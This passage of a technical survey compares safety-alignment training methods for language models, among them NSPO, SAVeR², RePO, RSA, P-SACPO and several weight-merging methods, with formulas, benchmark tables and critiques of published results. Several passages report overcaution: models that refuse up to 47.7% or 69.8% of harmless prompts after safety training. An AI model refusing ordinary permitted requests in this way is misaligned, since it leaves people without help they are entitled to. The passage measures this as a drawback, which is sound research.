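Multiplying by P removes every part of the update that acts on directions the general examples use. If each matrix gives the same outputs as before, the next layer receives the same inputs, so the protection extends through the whole network. Niu and colleagues prove that the projection never makes a gradient larger, and that a small enough step along the projected gradient does not make the safety objective worse.

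The protection is exact only for the recorded examples and only when the eigenvalues are zero. They rarely are, so the method needs a cutoff. It preserves answers to other general prompts to the extent that those prompts use the same directions. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the update for each weight separately, which can move the update out of the null space.

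Unlike SPO, NSPO uses reinforcement learning. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, supplies the scores, so the method needs prompts but no preference pairs. Niu and colleagues also drop the KL penalty, arguing that it pulls the model back toward an unsafe reference model. The objective then contains only safety, so it has no joint optimum of the kind SACPO aims for, and the projection has to protect everything else.

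### Results on 14 benchmarks

Niu and colleagues trained two models on 11,000 samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, 40% of the dataset. The first seven rows below give the percentage of harmful responses, so lower is better. The other seven measure general ability, and higher is better. "DPO" refers to a run trained on safety preferences alone.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B, before | DPO | NSPO | Qwen2.5 7B, before | DPO | NSPO |
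|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| HarmBench | 7.5 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 18.3 | 0.5 |
| JailbreakBench | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 14.8 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 40.9 | 19.5 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| ALERT | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 63.8 | 57.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 71.7 |
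| SuperGPQA (knowledge) | 23.2 | 21.1 | 22.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 27.7 |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 96.2 | 93.6 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 75.4 | 62.6 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 80.7 | 82.0 |
| MATH | 27.6 | 22.9 | 27.1 | 74.8 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 37.8 | 35.6 | 39.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.4 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 26.1 | 24.1 |

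NSPO reduced harmful responses on every safety benchmark and left knowledge, mathematics and programming almost unchanged. Its largest drop was 2.9 points, for Llama on AlpacaEval, the test closest to everyday helpfulness. Bi-factorial preference optimization (BFPO) preserved general ability about as well by mixing general data into training, but led to more harmful responses than NSPO on most safety benchmarks.

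The comparison with DPO is weak evidence about SACPO, because the DPO runs used a penalty strength of 0.001, a tenth of the lowest value Wachi and colleagues tried. Both starting models had also already had safety training and were fairly safe, whereas a model trained only for helpfulness would need much larger changes to become safe. None of the seven general benchmarks measures refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

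An ablation tests the projection more directly. GRPO without a KL penalty made the models safe but damaged their general ability. Adding the penalty protected general ability but lost much of the safety. NSPO, which uses the projection, kept most of both. The ablation covers only one penalty setting, so it doesn't show that the projection beats every setting. The paper reports that setting as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another.

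Developers using NSPO must still balance safety against ability. Recording more general examples leaves a smaller null space, which preserves more ability but allows less safety training. Raising the eigenvalue cutoff does the opposite. Developers have to tune the cutoff and the number of examples, much as they tune λ in SACPO. The projection doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could also apply it to the gradients of SACPO's safety step. That would protect ability on the general prompts that safety pairs leave out, but Niu and colleagues did not try it.

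### Removing only the conflicting part

A less restrictive projection allows any safety update that does not push directly against reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning problems together with GRPO. Let v_s and v_r be the gradients for safety and reasoning. When their inner product is negative, the method replaces v_s with

v_s − ((v_s·v_r)/‖v_r‖²)·v_r

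This is the closest vector to v_s that does not oppose v_r. The remaining harm to reasoning from each step is then at most proportional to the square of the learning rate, so it shrinks quickly as the steps get smaller. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also applies orthogonal gradient projection to the alignment tax.

The guarantee depends on how accurately v_r is estimated. *SAVeR²* computes v_r from the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient, so that the projection removes less of the safety update. The estimate therefore leaves out the examples that the safety update would harm most.

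The largest model in the study is DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. Its score on a benchmark that tests whether a model's reasoning correctly identifies risks rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, while its accuracy on MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score for general ability fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, although the programming score fell by 6 points. Without the projection, that model scored 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test and 1.2 points lower on programming than with it, but these differences could be due to chance.

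The larger drawback was an increase in unnecessary refusals. Across three tests designed to provoke them, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Adding harmless prompts to the training data, and rewarding the model for recognizing and answering them, reduced this to 22.3%.

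## Limiting rare severe harm instead of average harm

SACPO and Safe RLHF limit a model's average harm, so very safe responses to some prompts can offset dangerous responses to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, where costs above zero are unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one of the two responses is unsafe.

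The same thing happened in training. Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. At the end of training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe. With their own method, only a few were.

### Penalizing every unsafe response

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost c with max(c, 0):

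maximize E[r] − λ·E[max(c, 0)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Every safe response now counts as zero, however safe it is, so it cannot offset an unsafe one. RePO trains with PPO and raises λ while the model gives unsafe responses, up to a cap. The goal is for every response to be safe, but because training uses a KL penalty and a finite λ, unsafe responses still have some probability.

For a fixed λ, this is the usual problem with −max(c, 0) as the safety function, so the two-step equality still holds. In theory, a developer could use this score in SACPO's safety step. But all safe responses have the same score, while annotators who compare two safe responses still rank one above the other. The developer would need safe-or-unsafe labels to find the pairs that should count as ties.

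Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO on two starting models. They used the cost model to judge responses to PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, and GPT-4o to judge responses to 100 of those prompts and to 418 risky prompts from other datasets.

| Model | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
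| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF on Llama is a clear case of safety compensation, because its average cost is well below zero but 23% of its responses are unsafe. SACPO did poorly on Llama because the weight of λ = 4 was too low instead. Its average cost is above zero, so the model failed even the average limit.

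RePO also had the lowest average cost on both models, so part of its lead may come from stronger safety training in general. On Llama, Peng and colleagues trained RePO with a learning rate 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF, so the difference between the two methods there may not be due only to max(c, 0), as they assume.

### Measuring the tail

A risk measure summarizes a distribution of outcomes in one number. The average is the simplest risk measure. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The two models below have the same average safety score but different tails.

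| Model | Safety scores | Average | Worst 10% | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on 90% of responses, −4 on 10% | 0.5 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| B | 1 on 99% of responses, −49 on 1% | 0.5 | −4 | −9 | −49 |

CVaR over the worst 10% does not separate the models, because it averages B's one terrible response with nine good ones. Over the worst 5%, B looks clearly worse. A developer therefore has to choose the percentage based on how rare the feared harm is. RePO's penalty barely separates the models, at 0.40 for A and 0.49 for B. It prevents safety compensation, but it counts ten mild failures the same as one failure that is ten times as severe.

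Another common choice is the entropic risk measure, (1/μ)·log E[exp(μ·c)], which gives high costs exponentially more weight. With μ = 0.1, the measure is −0.37 for A and 8.06 for B.

### A tail limit in two steps

The proof of the two-step equality adds r and λg inside an exponential, and CVaR is not an average of fixed scores. A standard formula gets around this. If p is the share of worst responses, CVaR is the smallest value, over all cutoffs t, of

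t + E[max(c − t, 0)]/p

A model therefore has a CVaR of at most d if, for some t,

E[max(c − t, 0)] ≤ p·(d − t)

For a fixed cutoff t, the CVaR limit is an ordinary limit on the average of max(c − t, 0). The best model is proportional to π_ref·exp((r − λ·max(c − t, 0))/β), and RePO's penalty is the case t = 0. Exact training in two steps, in either order, therefore still reaches the best model under a CVaR limit on complete responses. However, the right t depends on the final model's costs, so the developer has to search for t as well as λ.

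Reinforcement learning can avoid this search by measuring the tail during training. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which sorts the harm scores of the trained model's responses and compares them, rank by rank, with the reference model's. RAD requires the total improvement across ranks to reach a set amount. Developers can give more weight to the worst ranks, and one choice of weights corresponds to CVaR. Ranks that get worse don't reduce the total, so RAD guarantees lower risk only if no rank with nonzero weight gets worse.

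Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, using three seeds. The cost model from training rated 97% of the CVaR version's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The CVaR version's worst responses were also less harmful, but it reduced average cost about 8% less than Safe RLHF did and was less helpful according to the reward model. On HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini chose the CVaR version's response 28.6% of the time and Safe RLHF's 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds.

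With RAD, a developer must set the risk level before training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one model that takes the risk level as an input, so the developer can change it without retraining.

### Risk at each token

Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA) adds risk measures to SACPO's two steps. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a risk measure, Φ, at each token instead of to the complete response. Let s be the prompt and the text so far, and z a possible next token. RSA gives z a reward score, Q_r(s, z), and a cost score, Q_c(s, z), based on how the reference model might continue. It calculates both scores backwards from the end of the response, applying Φ to the values that the next token could lead to.

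Such nested measures can be much more cautious than the same measure applied to complete responses. Suppose that each of two tokens independently goes badly half the time, and that the harm is 1 if both do and 0 otherwise. The worst half of the responses has an average harm of 0.5. Taking the worst half at each token gives 1, because this keeps only the bad outcome for the second token and then only the bad outcome for the first.

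At each position, the problem in Zhang and colleagues' proof amounts to

maximize E[Q_r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[Q_c] + β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ζ

where the averages are over the next token and ζ is the limit for that position. They assume that a response's reward and cost are sums over its tokens, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the Slater condition holds.

Each step then uses a modified DPO loss. For a safer response y_s and a less safe one y_u, the safety loss is

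loss = −log σ(u − α·(D(y_u) − D(y_s)))

As in SPO, u is the implicit reward of y_s minus that of y_u, both measured relative to π_r. The new term is

D(y) = β·(sum over positions in y of Φ[log(π_r(z|s)/π_θ(z|s))], with z drawn from π_r)

With α = 0, this is the loss of SACPO's safety step. The helpfulness step has the same form, but uses helpfulness pairs and takes π_ref as the reference. This step corresponds to Ra-DPO, an earlier method by the same group. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ra-DPO to keep a model from drifting too far from its reference.

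D also measures drift. Training treats D(y_s) as a constant, so the extra term acts only through D(y_u) and keeps the model close to π_r on the less safe response, y_u. The loss doesn't account for the severity of harm, so a pair whose worse response is rude is treated the same as a pair whose worse response explains how to build a bomb.

### Which equality RSA proves

With the scores fixed, the best choice at each token is proportional to

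π_ref(z|s)·exp(Q_r(s, z)/((1 + λ)β))·exp(−λ·Q_c(s, z)/((1 + λ)β))

Training can be split into two steps for any risk measure, however nonlinear, because Φ has already reduced the possible continuations to two fixed scores. The steps can come in either order if both scores come from the same reference model.

The result is weaker than SACPO's theorem because the scores describe how the reference model would continue, and the trained model will continue differently. Even if Φ is the plain average, the formula can miss the best distribution over complete responses. For example, suppose one opening token leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and another always leads to 1. If the reference model gives the two tokens equal probability, RSA's formula keeps them equal, since both average 1. With β = 1, the joint optimum gives the riskier token a probability of 61%, because the model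 can also learn to favor the continuation with reward 2.

The published theorem also contains two errors. First, the cost has a minus sign in the middle of the proof but a plus sign at the end, and the plus sign would make harmful tokens more likely. This error does not carry over to training, because the loss still favors the response that annotators labeled safer. Second, the proof needs a penalty of (1 + λ)β in the helpfulness step, but the method specifies β. With β, safety would get a weight of λ/(1 + λ) relative to reward, so a λ of 4 would act like 0.8.

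The derivation of the loss has a larger gap, because it replaces −Φ(X) with Φ(−X), which is valid for an average but not for CVaR or the entropic measure. If X is 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, its highest tenth averages 10, but the highest tenth of −X averages 0 instead of −10. So the derivation justifies the loss only for the average, not for the two risk measures Zhang and colleagues use.

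The loss also takes its cost scores from the helpfulness-aligned model π_r instead of π_ref, so the order of the training steps matters. Suppose an answer, once begun, turns harmful 10% of the time under π_ref and 50% of the time under π_r. If harm has a cost of 1, the worst fifth of continuations has an average cost of 0.5 under π_ref and 1 under π_r. A safety step that comes second would therefore penalize beginning the answer twice as heavily as one that comes first. Zhang and colleagues trained only with helpfulness first, so they did not test the effect of order.

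### RSA's experiments

Zhang and colleagues repeated much of the SACPO experiment, using Alpaca-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF and the same test prompts. They trained LoRA adapters on a compressed model and used DeepSeek-R1 to judge the responses. The baselines were DPO, Ra-DPO, SACPO and the three released Safe RLHF models.

They conclude that RSA beats SACPO and Safe RLHF on both qualities. Their Elo ratings mostly support the claim about Safe RLHF. The ratings favor RSA over SACPO among the versions that average model weights, but not among the plain two-step versions in the table below. Alpaca-7B is rated 1000, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

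| Label in the study | Helpfulness, SACPO | Helpfulness, RSA | Harmlessness, SACPO | Harmlessness, RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1070 | 1154 | 1115 | 1123 |
| 0.05 | 1141 | 1247 | 1301 | 1315 |
| 0.025 | 1243 | 1182 | 1394 | 1331 |
| 0.01 | 1267 | 1182 | 1389 | 1404 |

The labels match the penalties in SACPO's safety step. RSA is ahead on both qualities in the first two rows and behind on both in the third. Averaged over the four rows, the methods are within 11 points on helpfulness and 7 on harmlessness. RSA's safety step reduced helpfulness somewhat, since the Ra-DPO model trained only for helpfulness was rated 1257. Helpfulness rose as the penalty fell in this version of the SACPO baseline, the opposite of what Wachi and colleagues found with the original.

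Among the weight-averaged versions, RSA scores 57 to 203 points higher than SACPO on helpfulness at all six ratios used to mix the weights, and it scores higher on harmlessness at five. However, at four of the six ratios, SACPO's versions wrote the longest answers of any model, and in the published samples its weight-averaged model often repeats the same sentence until it reaches the length limit. At the other two ratios, RSA leads by 144 and 128 points on helpfulness, but on harmlessness it is 7 points ahead at one and 80 points behind at the other.

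To assess tail risk, Zhang and colleagues compare the spread of harmlessness scores in eight categories of harm and report that RSA's scores vary less than SACPO's. They do not report CVaR or the number of severely harmful responses. The 83 red-team prompts include only about ten per category, so the worst tenth of a category is a single response. The comparison also uses the weight-averaged versions of RSA and SACPO, so repetitive answers could have lowered SACPO's scores for reasons unrelated to rare harm.

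A second experiment trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and used R-Judge, which tests whether a model recognizes risky behavior in records of an AI agent's interactions.

| Model | Risky records flagged | Safe records passed | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.0% | 39.7% | 56.0% |
| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% | 62.5% |
| RSA, entropic measure | 91.0% | 30.8% | 68.7% |
| RSA, CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% | 68.8% |

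The F1 score combines the share of risky records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. RSA scores higher than SACPO, especially with CVaR, which leaves twice as many safe records unflagged. However, the percentages are consistent with a test of 200 risky and 214 safe records, on which flagging every record would give an F1 score of 65.1%, less than 4 points below RSA's. The test also measures whether a model can recognize risk in someone else's behavior, not how often its own answers are dangerous.

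### Harms too rare for the test set

A test with 83 prompts provides very little information about rare events. If a model gives a catastrophic answer to one red-team prompt in 1,000, the test has a 92% chance of missing the problem. Model B in the earlier example fails ten times as often, yet it would still have a 43% chance of showing no failures and getting a perfect average of 1. Even if a model passes all 83 prompts, its true failure rate could be as high as 3.5% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure, and the result would apply only to prompts of the same kind.

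Training has a similar limit, because CVaR on complete responses can give more weight to severe failures in the sample but cannot account for failures that never occurred there. RSA's extra term does consider every possible next token, including tokens the model would almost never choose, but only at positions within the training responses. It also measures how much a token's probability has changed without any information about whether the token leads to harm.

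## Merging model weights after training

Each new weight on safety normally takes another safety run. Wachi and colleagues avoid this with P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO that needs only one safety run however many balances a developer wants to try:

1. Train the helpfulness-aligned model, π_r, as before.
2. Run the safety step from π_r with a deliberately large weight, λ̄, which should be above λ*.
3. Average the two models' parameters. Each parameter of the merged model is 1 − q times its value in π_r plus q times its value in the safety-trained model.
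4. Test the merged model and adjust the mixing ratio, q, if it is not safe enough or has lost too much helpfulness.

The merged model is π_r, which has a safety weight of zero, at q = 0 and the safety-trained model at q = 1. If λ* lies between zero and λ̄, some value of q between 0 and 1 should bring the merged model close to the constrained optimum.

### What ideal mixing does

There is no exact theory of averaging parameters, but there is one for a related operation. For each complete response, take the two models' probabilities, raise them to the powers 1 − q and q, multiply them and rescale the results to add up to one. The safety-trained model, π_(r+λ̄g), is ideally proportional to π_r·exp(λ̄g/β), so

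π_r^(1−q)·π_(r+λ̄g)^q is proportional to π_r·exp(qλ̄·g/β)

This is the joint optimum for a safety weight of exactly qλ̄. The reward keeps its full strength because both models include it and their exponents add up to one. With λ̄ = 10, a developer who wants a safety weight of 4 would set q to 0.4.

In the three-response example, λ* is 1.195. A safety step with twice that weight, λ̄ = 2.39, gives response probabilities of (0.030, 0.779, 0.191) and an average safety of 0.94. Averaging this model's log-probabilities equally with those of π_r, then renormalizing, gives (0.25, 0.602, 0.148), which is the joint optimum. Averaging the probabilities instead, which is equivalent to picking one of the two models at random for each response, gives (0.407, 0.476, 0.117) and an average safety of 0.19.

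The result is different if the developer trains the safety model separately from π_ref. For such a model, π_g, with the same weight λ̄,

π_r^(1−q)·π_g^q is proportional to π_ref·exp(((1 − q)·r + qλ̄·g)/β)

Mixing now weakens both objectives, because each model was trained for only one of them. A larger λ̄ can make up for the lost safety, but the reward stays at 1 − q of its full strength. In the example, equal mixing gives (0.152, 0.604, 0.244), the same model we would get by stopping the helpfulness step halfway. It refuses 24% of the time instead of 15%.

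### From whole responses to model weights

Nobody can compute the ideal mixture for a real language model, because the rescaling requires a sum over all possible responses. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) approximates it one token at a time. Both models take the text so far as input and produce logits, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities for the next token. The method adds the two sets of logits in the proportions 1 − q and q, then picks a token from the result.

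For a single token, averaging logits is the same as multiplying probabilities and rescaling. Over a whole response it is only an approximation, because the method rescales at every token instead of once at the end. Mixing token by token therefore ignores whether the two models agree about what follows an opening. In the ideal mixture, disagreement makes the opening less likely, because the products of the models' probabilities for the possible continuations add up to less than one.

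For example, suppose that π_r and the safety-trained model each start to answer a risky question half the time, and otherwise give the same refusal. An answer turns harmful 90% of the time under π_r and 10% under the safety-trained model. The ideal equal mixture starts an answer 37.5% of the time, and 18.75% of its responses are harmful. Mixing token by token raises these figures to 50% and 25%. The approximation is worst at openings after which the models differ, and after a safety step those are likely to be the openings that can lead to harm.

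Averaging parameters, as P-SACPO does, adds another approximation. It would give the same logits as mixing the outputs if logits changed linearly with the parameters. This is nearly true for small changes, but the error grows roughly with the square of the distance between the two models. A larger λ̄ is more likely to exceed λ*, but it also allows the safety step to move the parameters further, which makes averaging less accurate.

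Liu and colleagues tested how well token-by-token mixing replaces retraining. They trained a model to summarize Reddit posts with a penalty strength of 0.1, then mixed it with its reference model to imitate strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. For comparison, they also trained a new model at each strength. When another language model judged the summaries of 1,000 posts, the mixed and retrained models performed similarly, even at strengths below 0.1, where q must be greater than 1 and the mixture goes beyond the trained model. However, a chat model with 7 billion parameters began to lose coherence at q = 10.

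Mixing logits doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Averaging the parameters avoids this, but Liu and colleagues found that it performed somewhat worse. They suggest using mixed logits to find a promising penalty strength and then retraining only at that value. With SACPO, a developer could find a good q this way and then run one more safety step with λ = qλ̄.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, avoid storing a second full model by adding one layer at the start of the network and training only that layer with DPO. To generate text, they run the network with and without this layer and mix the two sets of logits, using a weight q. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult instructions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a win rate of 3.6% at q = 0, 14.0% at 0.5, 24.4% at 1 and 34.3% at 2, compared with 26.2% for ordinary DPO on the whole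 network. Raising q can damage other abilities, though. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K fell from 82.2% at q = 0 to 72.7% at 1 and 65.5% at 2. The training data covered general preferences, so the experiment does not show how safety changes with q.

### P-SACPO's results

Wachi and colleagues merged the DPO model trained only for helpfulness with the model from their strongest safety step, which had λ̄ = 10. The win rates below are against Alpaca-7B, on the same prompts as in their main experiment.

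| Mixing ratio (q) | Implied safety weight (qλ̄) | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (π_r) | 0 | 0.792 | 0.490 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.798 | 0.545 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.787 | 0.651 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 0.764 | 0.768 |
| 1 (safety-trained) | 10 | 0.627 | 0.793 |

The merged models do not match models trained at the implied weights. At q = 0.5 the merged model should behave as if λ were 5, and so be slightly safer than the model trained with λ = 4. Instead, it scored 10 points higher for helpfulness and 15 points lower for harmlessness than the λ = 4 model, which scored 0.685 and 0.805 respectively. The gap in harmlessness is more than twice its standard error. We therefore cannot infer λ* from a merging ratio that works well, although Wachi and colleagues describe P-SACPO as a way to find λ* approximately.

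The merged models are still useful. At q = 0.75, the merged model scores only 2.5 points lower on harmlessness than the safety-trained model and almost 14 points higher on helpfulness. It also scores higher on both measures than the model trained with λ = 2, by 4 and 7 points, although those leads could be due to chance.

Averaging may preserve helpfulness because it moves all the parameters back toward π_r, including those that matter mainly for ordinary requests. The helpfulness test used harmless prompts, for which most reasonable answers are about equally safe, so an exact safety step would change the model's answers little. Much of the fall from 0.792 to 0.627 is therefore probably a side effect of training on risky questions.

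### Merging separately trained models

For comparison, Wachi and colleagues also averaged the weights of their helpfulness-only and safety-only DPO models, which they call naive merging. Their results table labels the three naive merges 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, so at least one label is wrong. Helpfulness falls and harmlessness rises from the first row to the last, which suggests that the safety model's share was 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The labels seem to give the helpfulness model's share, with the last 0.5 a misprint for 0.25. The table below uses the corrected shares.

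| Share of safety-trained model | Helpfulness, P-SACPO | Helpfulness, naive | Harmlessness, P-SACPO | Harmlessness, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.798 | 0.816 | 0.545 | 0.588 |
| 0.5 | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.617 |
| 0.75 | 0.764 | 0.694 | 0.768 | 0.690 |

Wachi and colleagues conclude that P-SACPO performs better than naive merging, but naive merging scores higher on both measures at a share of 0.25. P-SACPO scores higher at the other two shares, leading by 7.0 points on helpfulness and 7.8 on harmlessness at 0.75. If the results were independent, the standard errors of these two differences would be about 5.5 and 6.9 points, so even the largest gaps are inconclusive.

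The helpfulness results follow the pattern the formulas predict. At a share of 0.75, naive merging should leave the reward at a quarter of its strength, and its helpfulness is furthest behind at that share. The harmlessness results do not fit the formulas. Both safety models used a penalty of 0.01, so the safety terms should be equally strong in both kinds of merge. Naive merging should then be safer, because its weaker reward pushes less toward harmful answers, but its harmlessness win rate is lower at shares of 0.5 and 0.75.

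### Soups and preference vectors

Other researchers have developed merging methods for the same problem that differ in what they train and combine. The main ones are rewarded soups (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarded soups*), preference vectors (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*), and the method in *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

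| Method | Models to train | How to combine them | Training for two objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SACPO | One for helpfulness, then one for safety starting from it | Weighted average | 2 DPO runs |
| Naive merging | One for each objective, from the same start | Weighted average | 2 DPO runs |
| Rewarded soups | One for each reward, from the same start | Weighted average | 2 reinforcement learning runs |
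| Bone Soup | One for each of several mixtures of the rewards | Weighted sum, with coefficients calculated from the mixtures | 2 reinforcement learning runs, plus short trials |
| Preference vectors | Two for each objective, one of them with reversed labels | Starting model plus the differences between the pairs | 4 DPO runs |

Rewarded soups apply naive merging to models trained with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The alternative is to train a new model on a weighted sum of the rewards for every balance a user might want. Rame and colleagues compared the two approaches on summarization, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and two reward models. They measured the area between each method's set of trade-offs and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for the soup and 0.340 for the separately trained models. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for the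 soup and 1.186 for the separately trained models. Two training runs therefore gave about the same range of trade-offs as training a model for each balance. However, these rewards measured completeness and factuality, which probably conflict less than helpfulness and safety do.

The method relies on linear mode connectivity, which requires the merged model to score at least as high on every reward as the same weighted average of the original models' scores. Rame and colleagues prove that this approximately holds for a simplified kind of reward when the models' parameters stay close together. The property fails for networks trained from scratch, so the models need a shared pretrained starting point. P-SACPO's win rates meet the condition in five of six cases, all but harmlessness at q = 0.25. Naive merging meets it in four, missing it for harmlessness at shares of 0.5 and 0.75.

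Even when merging works smoothly, it can miss the best available model. Xie and colleagues show this with a model that has two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r_1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r_2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best models for the two rewards are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and their average is (2, 0). But the best model for an equal mixture of the rewards is at (2, −0.6), because r_2 falls more steeply than r_1 as y moves away from its best value. The averaged model scores 0.9 below the best possible value on this mixture.

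Bone Soup trains each model on a mixture of the rewards instead of a single reward. With mixtures of 60% and 40%, the trained models are at about (2.2, −0.71) and (1.8, −0.45). Their average is (2, −0.58), which scores less than 0.001 below the best value. If a user wants one of the trained mixtures, the method uses that model unchanged. For other preferences, it solves for the coefficients that produce the right combination of rewards. A user who cared about only one of the rewards would get coefficients of 3 and −2, so the merged model can lie well outside the range between the trained models.

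Xie and colleagues tested this on helpfulness and harmlessness with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They measured the area covered by each method's trade-offs, so this time a larger value is better. Bone Soup scored 1.24, rewarded soups 1.06 and the token-by-token mixing method of Shi and colleagues 1.08. Part of Bone Soup's lead may come from an extra step that moves the merged model further from its starting point, which Xie and colleagues found improved their results. To choose the mixtures, they tried three options, each for 20% of the normal training steps, which adds up to 60% to the amount of training. They scored this task with reward models and used no human evaluators.

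Liang and colleagues train one model on the original helpfulness comparisons and another on the same comparisons with the labels reversed, then subtract the second model's parameters from the first's to get a preference vector. They compute another vector for harmlessness and add both to the starting model. Averaging weakens each objective, but the coefficients of preference vectors don't have to add up to one, so both objectives can keep their full strength. In an ablation with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, adding only the changes from the two models trained on the original labels gave a harmlessness score of 1.27 and a helpfulness score of 1.45. Using the reversed models as well raised these scores to 3.25 and 2.00.

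That improvement may simply come from a stronger adjustment. In the ideal case, a model trained on reversed labels learns the negative of the reward, so subtracting it counts the reward twice, which has the same effect as halving β. In practice, the weight changes from the original and reversed labels had cosine similarities of about −0.7, so they were not exact opposites. If the two changes are equally large, their difference is about 1.8 times as large as either one. Multiplying the changes from the original labels by 1.8 would therefore give a fairer comparison.

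Liang and colleagues also compared preference vectors with rewarded soups, Safe RLHF and BFPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with scores from GPT-4o and refusal rates for harmless factual questions.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal rate | Training time on eight H100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% | 4 hours |
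| Rewarded soups | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% | 31 hours |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% | 1 hour |

Preference vectors are the most helpful but less harmless than the two methods that use reinforcement learning. Most of the time saved comes from using DPO. When Liang and colleagues built the vectors with PPO instead, the harmlessness score from their preference model rose from 3.25 to 5.93, but the refusal rate rose to 69.8%. The PPO vectors also varied much more between random seeds, with an average cosine similarity of 0.21 for harmlessness, compared with 0.999 for DPO. Liang and colleagues did not test SACPO or P-SACPO, so there is no direct evidence on whether four training runs from the same starting model are better than two in sequence.

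### When merging loses safety

Merging can remove one safety behavior while leaving another mostly intact. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and another to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two with equal weights.

| Model | Correct harm ratings | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
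|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Simple average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |

Three more complex merging methods gave similar results, with at most 12.9% of ratings correct. A developer who tested only refusals would conclude that the merge had worked.

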